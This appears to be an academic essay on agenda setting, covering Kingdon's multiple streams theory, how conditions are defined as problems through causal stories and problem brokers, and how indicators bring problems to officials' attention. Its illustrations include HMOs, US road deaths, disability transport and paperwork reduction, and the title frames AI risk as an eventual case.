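# How conditions become policy problems: indicators, focusing events and the case of AI risk

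## Kingdon's account of how issues reach the agenda

Agenda setting is the process by which governments come to attend to some matters and not others. Officials could act on thousands of things, such as medicine prices or the state of bridges, but have time for only a few. Political scientists study this selection separately from later decisions, because legislatures don't vote on matters that nobody in government is considering. A condition is something people dislike but put up with, and it becomes a problem when officials think government should do something about it, which happens to only a few conditions. This selection matters for AI risk, meaning serious harm that AI systems might cause through misuse, accident or loss of control, because experts can worry about a danger for years before a government takes it up, if it ever does.

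John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, set out one of the most widely used accounts of agenda setting in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon (2011), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies, 1976, 1977, 1978, 1979 [United States]*, the description that accompanies his archived data, gives his subject as "how issues get to be issues in the first place". He left aside how Congress votes and how presidents make up their minds.

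Kingdon defined the agenda as the subjects to which government officials, and people outside government who work closely with them, are paying serious attention at a given time. A subject that newspapers cover or voters worry about is not on this governmental agenda until officials attend to it too. Within it is a shorter list, which Kingdon called the decision agenda, of items on which officials are about to decide, such as a bill nearing a vote or a regulation close to signature. A subject can stay on the governmental agenda for years, with hearings, speeches and commissioned reports, without reaching the decision agenda. Kingdon also distinguished the agenda from the alternatives, the options among which officials choose once a subject has their attention. In his account, presidents and other prominent politicians do much to set the agenda, while civil servants, academics and other specialists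 mostly work out the alternatives.

### How he studied it

Kingdon found out what was on the agenda by asking the people whose attention constituted it. In the summers of 1976 to 1979 he interviewed congressional and executive officials, and the lobbyists, journalists, academics and consultants around them, about health and transport policy. The archive holds write-ups of 247 interviews. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, writes of more than 240 participants, but the number of people must be smaller, because Kingdon went back to earlier respondents in 1978 and spoke to nobody new in 1979. The repeat interviews let him see a subject gain or lose the attention of the same people from one summer to the next.

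Kingdon took notes instead of taping his interviews because he thought people used to reporters would be guarded in front of a microphone. Two coders then rated each write-up for how prominent various subjects were and how much various actors mattered. In most of the book's analysis, a subject counted as prominent only if the respondent raised it unprompted and gave it at least some weight. If it came up in reply to a question, it was grouped with subjects the respondent never mentioned. This strict rule is sensible for measuring attention, since almost any official will agree that a problem is serious when an interviewer asks about it. Kingdon added 23 case studies, for which two coders judged how important each possible influence had been and discussed their disagreements with him.

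Kingdon's sample was not random and the wording of his questions varied, so the percentages in the book describe only his respondents, not Washington as a whole. Without tapes, nobody can check the write-ups against what people said. The evidence covers two policy fields in one country over four years. Kingdon thought his theories might apply well beyond those two fields, but the interviews could not establish that.

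### The garbage can

Kingdon adapted a theory of how universities and similar organisations make decisions, the garbage can model of organizational choice, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. They were arguing against the textbook sequence in which an organisation notices a problem, settles its aims, has its staff work out the options and then picks the best one. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a guide for researchers, people in the organisations the model describes can interpret the same situation in several ways and have little time to settle on one. They are often unsure what they want, have a poor grasp of how their organisation produces its results, and come and go during the discussion.

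Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing therefore arrive independently of one another. A meeting is a garbage can into which people throw whatever they have with them, and the decision depends on what is in it that day. The contents include what Cohen, March and Olsen call "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

Kingdon changed this model to fit a national government. Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that Kingdon combined the participants and the occasions for choosing into a single "politics" stream so that he could concentrate on the content of policy. This left three streams, which run side by side most of the time.

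### Three streams and a health plan

Kingdon's book includes a case that illustrates every part of his theory, the rise of the health maintenance organization (HMO) under President Nixon. An HMO provides its members with medical care for a fixed payment in advance. Around 1970, most American doctors instead charged a fee for each service, so they earned more when they provided more services.

The problem stream is the process by which people notice conditions, define them as problems and compete for officials' attention to them. Kingdon named three ways a problem comes to notice. Indicators are measurements, such as an unemployment rate, that officials use to judge how large a condition is and whether it is changing. A focusing event is a sudden event, such as an air crash, that draws public and official attention to a problem. Feedback is what officials learn about how existing programmes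 are working, from evaluations, complaints and their own experience. In the HMO case the problem was cost. Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the federal programmes for the elderly and the poor, in 1965, and within five years rising medical prices were straining the federal budget. Officials could see this in their own accounts without a disaster drawing their attention to it.

In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard most of them. Kingdon compared it to a primeval soup in which ideas bump into one another, combine and mostly die out. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, he thought a proposal survives only if it looks workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and stands some chance with the public and elected politicians. Meeting these conditions can take many years. Prepaid medical care already had a long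 history by 1970, most visibly in the Kaiser health plans on the West Coast. Paul Ellwood, a physician who ran a research group in Minneapolis, had come to favour something similar because he thought fee-for-service payment rewarded doctors for treating illness and gave them no reason to prevent it. According to *HMOs Competition and Government* (1975), advocates also claimed that competition from HMOs would push conventional doctors to become more efficient and so hold down costs for everyone, including patients who never joined one.

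The politics stream consists of changes in the national mood, in organised interests and in who holds office. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean the climate of opinion as politicians and officials perceive it, which may not match the polls. Nixon's Republican administration was new, and Democrats in Congress were pressing for national health insurance. His officials wanted a health proposal of their own, preferably one that relied on private competition, and some of them came from California and knew the Kaiser plans.

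In early 1970 Ellwood met senior officials of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and offered them HMOs as an answer to rising costs. Kingdon called this joining of a problem to a proposal at a politically favourable moment "coupling", and he called people like Ellwood, who put their time and reputation into getting a proposal adopted, "policy entrepreneurs". Nixon recommended HMOs to Congress in February 1971. *HMOs Competition and Government* records that a white paper from the department later that year set a goal of 1,700 HMOs by 1980. Congress passed an HMO Act in 1973. This order of events fits the garbage can model, because the proposal came first, out of a different worry, and its advocate later attached it to the problem of rising costs.

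Ellwood had used what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of being taken up. A window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the political situation changes. Some windows open on a schedule, as with elections and annual budgets, while others follow a catastrophe. Attention usually moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so windows mainly benefit people who already have a proposal ready. Most windows close before anyone uses them.

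Kingdon held that a change in the problem stream or the politics stream can by itself put a subject on the governmental agenda, but that the subject is much more likely to reach the decision agenda once someone has joined all three streams. DeLeo and colleagues, however, state that the three streams must be coupled for agenda setting to occur at all. In 2015 Nicole Herweg and colleagues proposed a tidier version, summarised by Signé, with two couplings. The first joins a problem to a proposal and gets a worked-out plan onto the agenda. The second, in which party strength and veto powers count for more, gets the plan adopted. Either way, a burst of official attention to a subject is weak evidence that a law will follow.

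### Are the streams independent?

The most disputed claim in the theory is that the three streams run independently until someone couples them. Critics reply that the same people often work in more than one stream. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller studied school policy in Texas and found it hard to separate the problem and policy streams, because the people who raised the problems also proposed the solutions.

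A case from Kingdon's own field is also hard to reconcile with strict independence between the streams. Sledge (2023) argues that health insurance became important to Nixon's domestic programme through what he calls policy escalation. Officials planned to replace the main cash welfare programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, with a guaranteed minimum income, and working out how this would affect other programmes led them to health insurance. Sledge is writing about health insurance in general, not HMOs in particular, so his account is compatible with Kingdon's. But in his account a proposal in one field raised a problem in another, which strict independence would rule out. The theory itself also implies some dependence, since Cairney and Zahariadis conclude from it that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

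Defenders answer that the streams' independence is an analytical assumption. Cairney and Zahariadis note that Kingdon separated the streams for analysis, partly to reflect an American division of labour in which, for example, the president raises problems and the bureaucracy develops solutions. DeLeo and colleagues likewise treat independence as an assumption the theory took from the garbage can model. On this view, the assumption should be judged by whether it helps researchers to ask separately who is pressing the problem, who has a proposal and who holds power, and then to look for the moment when the three came together.

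That seems a fair defence, but a researcher who assumes independence at the outset cannot then offer the case as evidence for it. The assumption is also less safe in a small policy community, where the people who draft proposals may be the same few who draw attention to problems, than in Washington, with its thousands of specialists. It may also fit technology policy poorly. Signé reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that the largest technology companies now work in every stream at once, drawing attention to some issues over others, presenting their own platforms as the solution, and paying for lobbying and research. If that is right, such companies have much less need to wait for a window than Ellwood had.

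### How far the theory travels

Researchers have applied the theory well beyond the US federal government. In a 2016 review, Michael Jones and colleagues found 311 articles since 2000 that applied it in earnest. Cairney and Zahariadis report that 132 of these studies dealt with the United States, 205 with European countries or the European Union, and 140 with other places. The totals overlap because many articles compared several countries. The studies covered at least 65 countries, and about a third dealt with policymaking below the national level.

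DeLeo and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2014 to 2022. They found 3,459 articles that cited Kingdon or the main handbook chapters on his theory, and kept the 334 whose abstracts said the article applied it. The number of these articles published each year rose from 19 in 2014 to 59 in 2022. Health was still the most common subject, at 27 per cent. Jones and colleagues had also counted which parts of the problem stream researchers examined (indicators, focusing events or feedback), but DeLeo and colleagues did not repeat that count.

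These counts are evidence that the theory is popular, and only indirectly that it is true. Fewer than one in ten of the articles that cited it in the later period went on to apply it. Jones and colleagues complained that researchers used Kingdon's terms without sharing definitions of them, which makes their case studies hard to combine. The problem is worst for the term "window". Cairney and Zahariadis report the objection that windows tend to be identified after the event, when the author already knows that the policy changed. Unless a researcher can describe what an open window looks like before anyone has used it, saying that a window was open adds little to saying that the policy passed.

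Researchers who have looked closely at other countries have usually kept the basic structure of Kingdon's account and changed the details. Nikolaos Zahariadis compared privatisation in Britain, France and Germany and found that the streams came together in each country, but with different problems and motives. For Britain, where one party normally controls both the government and Parliament, he reduced the politics stream to a single measure, the ideology of the governing party. Studies of smaller or poorer countries have had to allow for problems and proposals that arrive from abroad, which Kingdon could largely ignore because he was writing about the United States. In Burkina Faso, for example, Valéry Ridde traced national policies to international initiatives.

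In Kingdon's account, specialists drop a proposal that looks unworkable or spend years softening it. Zhu, in a 2008 study, described a Chinese case in which the reverse happened. The proposal was politically acceptable but beyond what the bureaucracy could handle by routine, and this difficulty drew the outside attention needed to change established rules. This is a single case, but in it one of Kingdon's conditions for a proposal's survival had the opposite effect, so anyone who applied his Washington-based list unchanged would have predicted the wrong result.

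## How a condition is defined as a problem

According to Kingdon, a condition becomes a problem when "we come to believe that we should do something about" it (quoted in Knaggård 2013, *Framing the Problem*). This can happen without the condition getting any worse, if officials change their minds about what is tolerable or find out that somebody could have prevented it. A condition can also get much worse without ever being defined as a problem.

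Road deaths in the United States show how the definition of a problem affects who is held responsible and which remedies are proposed. By the mid-1960s about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Nobody disputed this, but people disagreed about the cause. Those who blamed bad driving held motorists responsible and asked for driver education, stricter licensing and more police. Those who blamed the cars held manufacturers responsible and wanted rules on seat belts, brakes and steering columns. Others blamed the roads, which often had no barrier between opposing lanes and had poles at the edge. They held highway departments responsible and wanted money for rebuilding. These explanations can all be true of one crash. For example, a drunk driver misses a bend, hits a pole that an engineer placed too close to the road, and dies because the impact drives the steering column into his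 chest.

### Values, comparisons and categories

Kingdon thought people come to see a condition as a problem by comparing it with their values, comparing their own performance with somebody else's, or putting the subject into a different category. Knaggård (2015) explains in *The Multiple Streams Framework and the Problem Broker* that indicators, focusing events and feedback start the process, but somebody still has to interpret them.

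Whether people think the government should deal with a bad state of affairs depends on their values. Someone who thinks adults should bear the risks they choose can regret road deaths and still see no role for the state, while someone who thinks buyers deserve protection from hidden dangers in products will want a law to prevent the same deaths. Knaggård adds that people can share an ideal but base it on different values. One politician may support education for everyone for the sake of freedom and another for the sake of equality, and the two may well want different school systems.

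Whether a condition looks like a problem can depend on what it is compared with, and people can pick a comparison that suits them. In the 1960s Americans died on the roads less often per mile driven than people in most other rich countries, so an official who compared the United States with Europe had little reason to worry. Comparing driving with flying would have shown that driving was far more dangerous. Rivalry between countries can also turn a condition into a problem. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) gives the example of the socialist governments of Eastern Europe, which competed with the West in welfare spending because they claimed to protect their citizens better.

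Kingdon's best-known example of a category is transport for disabled people. Katzmann reports in *Institutional Disability* that an estimated 13.4 million Americans had difficulty using public transport, and that Congress began to legislate on the issue only in the early 1970s. If the issue is classed as transport, the question is how to get people where they need to go at a reasonable cost, and subsidised taxis or vans booked by telephone look sensible. If it is classed as civil rights, disabled people are entitled to ride the same buses and trains as everyone else, which means fitting lifts to buses and elevators to subway stations.

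The choice between these categories also decided which evidence counted. The Cato Institute's *Regulation Gone Amok*, a 1980 attack on federal rules requiring accessible buses and subways, cites a Congressional Budget Office calculation that each bus or subway trip by a wheelchair user would cost $38 under the rules. By the same calculation, a trip by taxi or specially equipped car would cost about $7, and disabled people would make many more trips. This argument is powerful for people who already see the subject as transport, but much less so for those who see it as discrimination, since opponents of racial segregation never had to show that integrated buses cost less per trip. Katzmann, in *Transportation Policy*, bases the case for access on citizenship, because people who cannot travel cannot easily take a job or exercise their other rights.

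Organisations of disabled people were also divided. The main lobby for the rules, a coalition of 75 groups, insisted on access to ordinary transport and rejected special services. Katzmann concludes that federal policy was erratic for two decades partly because the institutions could not choose between the two approaches. Congress eventually adopted both in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which required lifts or ramps on new buses and a separate service for people who still could not use them.

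### What a definition contains

A category is only one part of a definition. In *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice*, Rochefort and Cobb (1993) complained that the concept of problem definition was still immature, although definition is part of every stage of policymaking. They listed what people argue about when they define a problem.

Cause usually matters most, because it identifies who should change or pay. Severity is how bad the harm is for the people it reaches. Incidence is how many people it reaches, which groups they belong to, and whether the number is growing. A novel problem attracts attention because people aren't used to it, but its novelty also means that nobody has a tested remedy. Proximity is whether the audience thinks the harm could happen to them. Nearly every American voter, for example, could think this about a car crash. People call a problem a crisis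 to claim that it is both severe and urgent, but so many groups use the word that it has lost some of its force.

Rochefort and Cobb's elements of a problem definition also include the group that suffers or causes the harm, because audiences sympathise with some people more than others. In a drunk-driving case, a child in the back seat gets more sympathy than the driver. The last element is the solution. People argue about whether one exists, whether it is acceptable and whether anyone can afford it. Some judge a measure mainly by whether it works, while others support it because they think it is right in itself. Someone may favour prison for drunk drivers even while doubting that it deters anyone.

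These headings help in analyzing a definition, but they aren't weighted, so nobody can use them to predict which conditions will become problems. Road deaths, for example, were severe, common and close to home for decades before Congress acted on the design of cars.

People can also simplify a problem by choosing which of its effects to care about. A National Academies report on alcohol policy gives the example of someone who cares above all about the appearance of sobriety in public, and who can choose measures that only keep drunkenness out of view. That person will be more confident about the policy than someone who also counts crashes, liver disease and violence at home, but only because the narrower aim leaves out most of the harm.

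*The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989) traces in detail the effects of one change in how the problem of US government paperwork was defined. Both before and after the change, federal agencies needed information to run their programmes and the public resented filling in forms to supply it.

Until 1974 officials used what Weiss calls the Government Intelligence definition. They assumed that agencies knew what they needed to ask and that citizens who complained didn't appreciate this need. They considered a burden unreasonable only if two agencies asked the same people for the same thing, so the remedy was to check for duplication. Congress gave that job to the Bureau of the Budget in the Federal Reports Act of 1942, and the bureau approved nearly every request it saw.

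After 1974 the Paperwork Reduction definition replaced the earlier one. Its supporters held that bureaucrats would always ask for too much, because agencies benefited from the information while other people bore the burden of providing it. Complaints were now legitimate, and the remedy was to ration what agencies could ask. President Gerald Ford told small business owners that the federal government sent out 5,146 different forms, and in March 1976 he ordered agencies to cut the number they used by a tenth before the end of June. Agencies often complied by stapling several short forms together into a long one. Ford then asked them to cut the time people spent on forms by 7 million hours. In 1980 Congress repealed the 1942 act and wrote the new definition into the Paperwork Reduction Act.

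Weiss argues that a definition affects which solutions look legitimate, who gets to take part and which measures of success people watch. The staplers are good evidence for the last effect, since they helped only because the White House had decided to count forms. It is harder to tell how much the definition achieved on its own. Ford was running a wider campaign against regulation, with support from business lobbyists, so the new definition arrived together with the political pressure for it, and a single case cannot separate their effects.

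### Causal stories

Political scientists have written more about cause than about any other part of a problem's definition. Stone (2022) argues in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, a reprint of a 1989 essay, that people turn a condition into a problem largely by telling a story about who or what caused the harm. As long as people attribute a harm to fate, they cannot demand that government prevent it, so someone first has to present it as something people can control.

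Stone sorted these stories into four categories by asking whether someone guided the action that led to the harm and whether someone intended the consequence.

| Type of cause | Action | Consequence | Stone's examples | A road death told this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Unguided | Unintended | Weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok | The car slid on ice that nobody could have seen |
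| Mechanical | Unguided | Intended | Machines that work as designed but do harm, people who carry out another's will | The rigid steering column worked exactly as its designers drew it, and killed the driver |
| Inadvertent | Purposeful | Unintended | Side effects nobody foresaw, carelessness, neglect | The driver took the bend too fast, or the engineer never considered what a car would do to the pole |
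| Intentional | Purposeful | Intended | Assault, oppression, conspiracies | The manufacturer knew the design would kill people and sold it anyway |

The cells matter because each carries a different amount of blame. People who want action try to move a harm towards the intentional cell, where there is somebody to accuse. The accused prefer the accidental cell, because nobody is to blame for an accident. If that fails, they can call the harm inadvertent and argue either that they could not have foreseen it or that the victim was careless.

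Most disputes are over whether a cause is inadvertent or intentional. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a teaching text, lists companies that chose higher profits over pollution control as an example of intentional cause. Read strictly, the table would class this as inadvertent, since the companies wanted the profit and the pollution was a side effect. It is treated as intentional because of the claim that the companies knew about the harm and accepted it. Stone calls this calculated risk. Reformers favour this argument because they need to prove only that the companies knew about the harm, which is easier than proving that anyone wanted the victims to suffer.

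American car manufacturers largely escaped blame for road deaths until the 1960s. The leading voices on road safety were insurers, the National Safety Council and bodies funded by the car industry, and their advice was mostly about careful driving. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked this view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Its subtitle, *The Designed-In Dangers of the American Automobile*, offered a causal story that blamed the design of the cars. Nader argued that manufacturers knew how to make crashes survivable but had spent the money on styling.

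Nader's argument worked partly because it changed the question from why cars crash to why people die when they do. The industry could blame crashes on bad driving, but it had no such answer for the deaths. Engineers and doctors who studied injuries had pointed out that a crash involves a second collision, when the occupants hit the inside of the car, and driver education can't change what they hit. General Motors then discredited itself by hiring private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966.

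Congress passed two laws that September. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, and the Highway Safety Act made states run programmes covering areas such as driver licensing and road design. Congress therefore continued to blame drivers and roads while also blaming manufacturers. Reformers had to get one more cause accepted, which was easier than disproving the others.

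Some causes do not fit the table. Americans also die on the roads because they live where they must drive to work, to school and to the bar, which is the result of many separate decisions over decades about housing, highways and buses. Stone recognised such complex causes and thought them weak in politics because nobody can be held responsible for them. If she is right, how widely people accept a cause depends partly on whether they can blame someone for it, which has little to do with how much harm the cause does.

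### Who does the defining

Some people can define a problem for everyone else, as Nader did in 1965 with no public office and no large organisation behind him. Gusfield calls this ability ownership in *The Culture of Public Problems*, a 1981 study of drinking and driving. The owner of a problem is the person or group others turn to for an account of what the problem is and what to do about it. Other groups work hard to disown a problem so that nobody asks them to pay for it. For example, car makers in the 1950s were happy to support safety campaigns but were anxious not to own the problem of road deaths.

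In *The Culture of Public Problems*, Gusfield separates causal responsibility (who or what produced a harm) from political responsibility (who has the duty to deal with it). The two often fall on different parties. For example, a driver may cause a crash while the manufacturer has the duty to fit a collapsible steering column. Congress adopted roughly this division of responsibility in 1966.

Ownership of a problem can change without much change in the law. The 1966 legislation stayed in force, but in the early 1980s public attention returned to the driver, particularly the drunk driver. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. The Communication Initiative, in a summary of the group's methods, calls it arguably responsible for hundreds of changes to state and federal law in a very short time. Legislators were responding to other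 pressures too, but few people in the United States now discuss the subject without the group's definition in mind.

Knaggård uses the term "problem broker" for anyone who presents a condition as a public problem and tries to get policymakers to accept that view. A problem broker says that government must do something, while a policy entrepreneur says what it should do. One person may do both, and Knaggård insists that the distinction is between tasks, not people. This is her answer to Robinson and Eller, whose criticism, based on Texas school policy, she calls misguided.

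The idea came from her study of Swedish and international climate policy between 1975 and 2007. She noticed scientists who pressed governments to treat climate change as a problem but refused to recommend policies. The clearest case is Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who became the first chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments. Bolin believed that scientists should only inform politicians, and he helped build the panel on that principle.

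In her 2013 paper Knaggård called such people knowledge brokers. She widened the term two years later because they use more than facts. To persuade an audience, a broker also has to say which value is at stake and give people a reason to feel strongly about it. Specialist civil servants will accept a case that rests mainly on evidence, while politicians, journalists and the public need more appeal to values and emotion. Many scientists dislike making such appeals and leave them to interest groups, which are more willing but have less authority.

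Knaggård explains a broker's success mainly by persistence, access and credibility. Bolin had little effect when he first tried to interest Swedish politicians in 1975, but he kept trying through the 1980s, and from 1986 to 1991 he was an expert adviser inside the government. People in Sweden who argued that climate change had natural causes got little attention, which Knaggård attributes to their lacking Bolin's position and standing. That may be right, but Sweden also had hardly any coal or oil industry to pay for a rival account, and we can't tell from one country which mattered more. Knaggård says that a general theory of successful brokering would need much more evidence. She also suggests, without testing it, that audiences may find victims especially credible, which would fit Lightner well.

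Not everyone accepts that the broker needs a separate name. *Policy entrepreneurs and problem definition*, a study of European student mobility, argues that entrepreneurs themselves define problems and then use those definitions to build coalitions for change. The two views are compatible if different people define the problem and promote a policy in some cases, while the same people do both in others. The separate term is most useful in fields that rely heavily on science, where the people who understand a danger may lack expertise in policy or not want to be seen recommending a policy.

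How brokers work also depends on the political system. In a democracy they can go to the press. Where the state controls the media, Herweg and colleagues expect successful brokers to come from the bureaucracy or the ruler's own circle, because nobody else can reach the decision-makers. Officials in such systems have good reason to report a flood but keep quiet about a failed policy, for which they may be punished. Herweg and colleagues offer these claims as hypotheses for others to test.

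Elections give policymakers a reason to listen to brokers. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, proposed that the more a condition could affect policymakers' chances of re-election, the more it matters to them. Once a government thinks a condition threatens its re-election, it is very likely to act. Herweg and colleagues later extended the argument to autocracies, where the equivalent is a threat to the regime's stability or to the supporters the ruler depends on.

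Unlike Kingdon's vaguer test, a test based on electoral threat gives researchers evidence to look for besides the fact that government acted, such as polls or what party managers said at the time. Such a threat is plausibly enough to turn a condition into a problem, but it does not seem to be necessary. It is hard to believe that any member of Congress expected to lose a seat over steering columns in 1966, or that wheelchair lifts decided an election. Civil servants also put many issues on the agenda, and they do not stand for election. Researchers also need evidence that the electoral threat existed before the government acted, or the explanation becomes circular.

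### Are problems found or made?

Much of this literature assumes that problems are social constructions. Knaggård writes that they do not exist until someone defines them, and Herweg and colleagues agree. The idea comes from sociology. Herbert Blumer argued in 1971 that sociologists were wrong to treat social problems as objective conditions that experts could identify, because a society has a problem only once its members collectively recognise one. Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse went further in *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They wanted sociologists to study the claims people make about a condition and leave aside whether it exists.

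Critics attacked the constructionist view from two sides. Robert Merton had already argued that a society can have latent problems, which are conditions that conflict with its values without its members noticing. On his view, an undetected poison in the water supply is a problem before anyone complains about it. Constructionists can reply that he uses the word "problem" differently, and under this report's definitions the poison is a condition until officials think they should act. But his point still counts against anyone who concludes that an unrecognised harm is less serious than a recognised one.

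Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch found a flaw in the method in 1985. Constructionist studies typically argue that a condition stayed the same while people's view of it changed, so the claims must have caused the change. But researchers can't say that a condition stayed the same without knowing what it was. Spector and Kitsuse had themselves treated the nature of marijuana as constant while official descriptions of it shifted, which was the sort of factual judgement they had told sociologists to avoid. Many constructionists accepted the criticism and now openly use statistics about conditions as context for the claims they study.

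Given that concession, how closely definitions follow conditions is an empirical question. The paperwork case suggests that a condition can change a great deal while its definition stays the same. Weiss records that federal data collection surged during the Korean War and again with the price controls of the early 1970s, and the old definition survived both. It collapsed after 1974, when a president took up the cause. Road deaths fit this pattern less neatly. US road deaths rose from about 36,000 in 1961 to about 51,000 in 1966, so Nader was writing while the condition was getting worse. The rise helps explain why people were ready to listen, but it cannot explain why they blamed the cars.

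Drinking and driving has been the main test case for this dispute. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, an appreciation of Gusfield's book, summarizes his argument that researchers and officials turned the subject into a drama about a "killer drunk", blaming crashes on the moral failings of individuals and paying little attention to institutions or the physical surroundings. Gusfield regarded this as a political and ethical choice that the facts did not require.

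There is strong evidence, however, that drinking raises the risk of a crash. According to *Drinking and Driving*, an encyclopedia article, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent has twice the crash risk of a sober one. At 0.08 the risk is ten times as high, and at 0.15, a typical level among arrested drivers, it is hundreds of times as high. Risk-taking people may both drink more and crash more, but the article reports near-universal agreement that alcohol itself causes crashes. Gusfield did not deny this. Barry Schwartz, reviewing his book for the *American Journal of Sociology*, read him as claiming that we learn more from research and law on the subject about our moral order than about the effects of drinking and driving.

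That claim seems too strong. A risk hundreds of times higher is a good reason to concentrate on drunk drivers, whatever one thinks of drinking. Gusfield's argument about the remedy is stronger. The risk curve gives no reason to prefer prison to late-night buses, or to ignore planning rules that put bars where customers can reach them only by car. People chose among those responses, and the image of the killer drunk made punishment look like the obvious one. The condition and one of its causes were facts that could be discovered, but people with their own values and interests decided which cause government should work on.

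### Can there be a problem without a remedy?

Some policy analysts have argued that a condition nobody can do anything about is not a problem. Aaron Wildavsky took this position in *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979), and David Dery developed a similar one in *Problem Definition in Policy Analysis* (1984). Dery wanted analysts to define problems as opportunities for improvement and to reject definitions that nobody could act on. Weiss follows him in treating some theory of how to make things better as part of a problem's definition.

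The idea that every problem includes its remedy is hard to reconcile with Kingdon's separate streams, because the problem stream would already contain what the policy stream is supposed to supply, leaving nothing to couple. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Wildavsky and Dery were telling analysts how to be useful, and a client can't use a definition that doesn't point to a remedy. Kingdon was describing what officials pay attention to, which may include things they don't know how to fix.

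President Ford's interest in paperwork gives Wildavsky some support. Congress and the independent agencies were blocking many of Ford's plans for regulatory reform, but the White House could largely control paperwork. He seems to have pressed the issue partly because he could do something about it. But having a remedy is clearly not enough to make a condition a policy problem. Ford Motor Company offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options on its 1956 models, ten years before Congress acted on the design of cars.

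The climate case counts against the stronger version of the claim. Swedish policymakers accepted climate change as a problem even though the scientists who brought it to them had deliberately offered no policies. Knaggård concedes that the scientists' account included the idea that emissions should fall, without specifying how. A defender of Wildavsky could call that a remedy, but it is a very vague one. It does not specify whether to use taxes, bans or nuclear power, which is what specialists in the policy stream argue about.

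*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how often politicians raise problems without proposing anything. It uses about 1.68 million tweets that US senators posted between 2008 and 2023, and two political scientists sorted a sample by hand. In the 3,467 tweets used to train the software, one coder classed 37 per cent as problems and the other 39 per cent, and both classed 21 per cent as solutions. The rest were birthday greetings, travel news and the like. The coders agreed on about nine tweets in ten.

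The figures show senators raising problems nearly twice as often as they propose remedies, but they overstate how often senators raise a problem alone, because each tweet could go into only one category even if it contained both. The examples of problem tweets include a statement that funding for food stamps needs to increase, which is a proposal, and a warning about climate change followed by praise for the Green New Deal. The figures also concern what senators tell the public, which may differ from what they work on.

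Wildavsky's claim is more plausible if it requires only that officials believe some action would help, even if nobody has designed it. This weaker version is close to Stone's point about fate, since people do not ask government to prevent what they think nobody can prevent. But it rules out few conditions, because governments can nearly always pay for research. In 1971, when most cancers had no cure, Congress passed the National Cancer Act to fund the search for cures.

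## Indicators and feedback

Anyone who wants officials to treat a condition as a problem has to persuade them that it is large or getting worse, and a number is usually the quickest way to do that. *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators* (Kristensen, Mortensen and colleagues, 2022) quotes one of Kingdon's interviewees as saying "it helps for a problem to be countable". Kingdon wrote that a countable problem "sometimes acquires a power of its own".

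A number can help turn a condition into a policy problem only after several steps, any of which can fail. Someone has to decide what to count, then count it the same way for long enough to produce a series. People have to notice that the series has changed or crossed some threshold, and roughly agree on what the change means. Officials then have to accept the number as authoritative, or they will argue about the statistics instead of the condition.

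### From a count to a problem

The US unemployment rate depends on whom the government chooses to count. It covers people without work who have looked for a job in the past four weeks. People who give up looking no longer count as unemployed, so the rate can fall even if none of them has found work. The government also publishes a broader rate, which includes many of those who have given up and people who want full-time work but can find only part-time work. The broader rate is often nearly twice as high, but the narrower one gets more news coverage. DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, cites Stone's view that deciding what to count, and how, is ultimately political.

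Building a statistical series takes money and an organisation willing to keep collecting the data, and sometimes there is neither. In 2015 the US government still had no reliable count of the people its police officers killed. The FBI relied on voluntary reports from police departments and recorded a little over 400 cases in a typical year. That year the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* started their own counts, and the *Post* found nearly 1,000 fatal shootings. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said it was embarrassing that newspapers had better figures than the government.

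A data series can also arrive too late to be much use. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Views on the U.S. Opioid Crisis*, data on American overdose deaths reveal the effect of the epidemic only 6 to 18 months later. Officials who rely on these data are responding to an earlier stage of the epidemic.

People notice a sudden jump more readily than a steady rise, but a steady rise can make news when it crosses a threshold. Overdose deaths in the United States had been rising for most of two decades when they passed 100,000 in twelve months in 2021. That number gave reporters a headline, although nothing about the drugs or the people taking them changed when it was reached. Some thresholds also have legal force. If a member state of the European Union runs a budget deficit above 3 per cent of its national income, the European Commission has to examine the case, whether or not voters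 have noticed. Such thresholds don't need much science behind them. Guy Abeille, a former French finance ministry official, has said that he and a colleague came up with the 3 per cent figure in under an hour in 1981, because President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule for turning down his ministers' requests.

People who notice a change in an indicator still have to interpret it, because the change may come from how the data are recorded. In 2014 inspectors found that police forces in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. The forces improved their recording, and violent crime in the police figures rose steeply over the next few years. The national crime survey, which asks people whether they have been victims, showed no such rise. An opposition politician could quote the police figures as evidence of a crime wave, and a minister could quote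 the survey to dispute it.

Officials mostly accept a statistic because they trust whoever produced it, and they can lose that trust. The UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from the police crime figures in January 2014, which made them easier to dismiss. In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after her agency published weak job figures and lowered its estimates for earlier months. He claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged.

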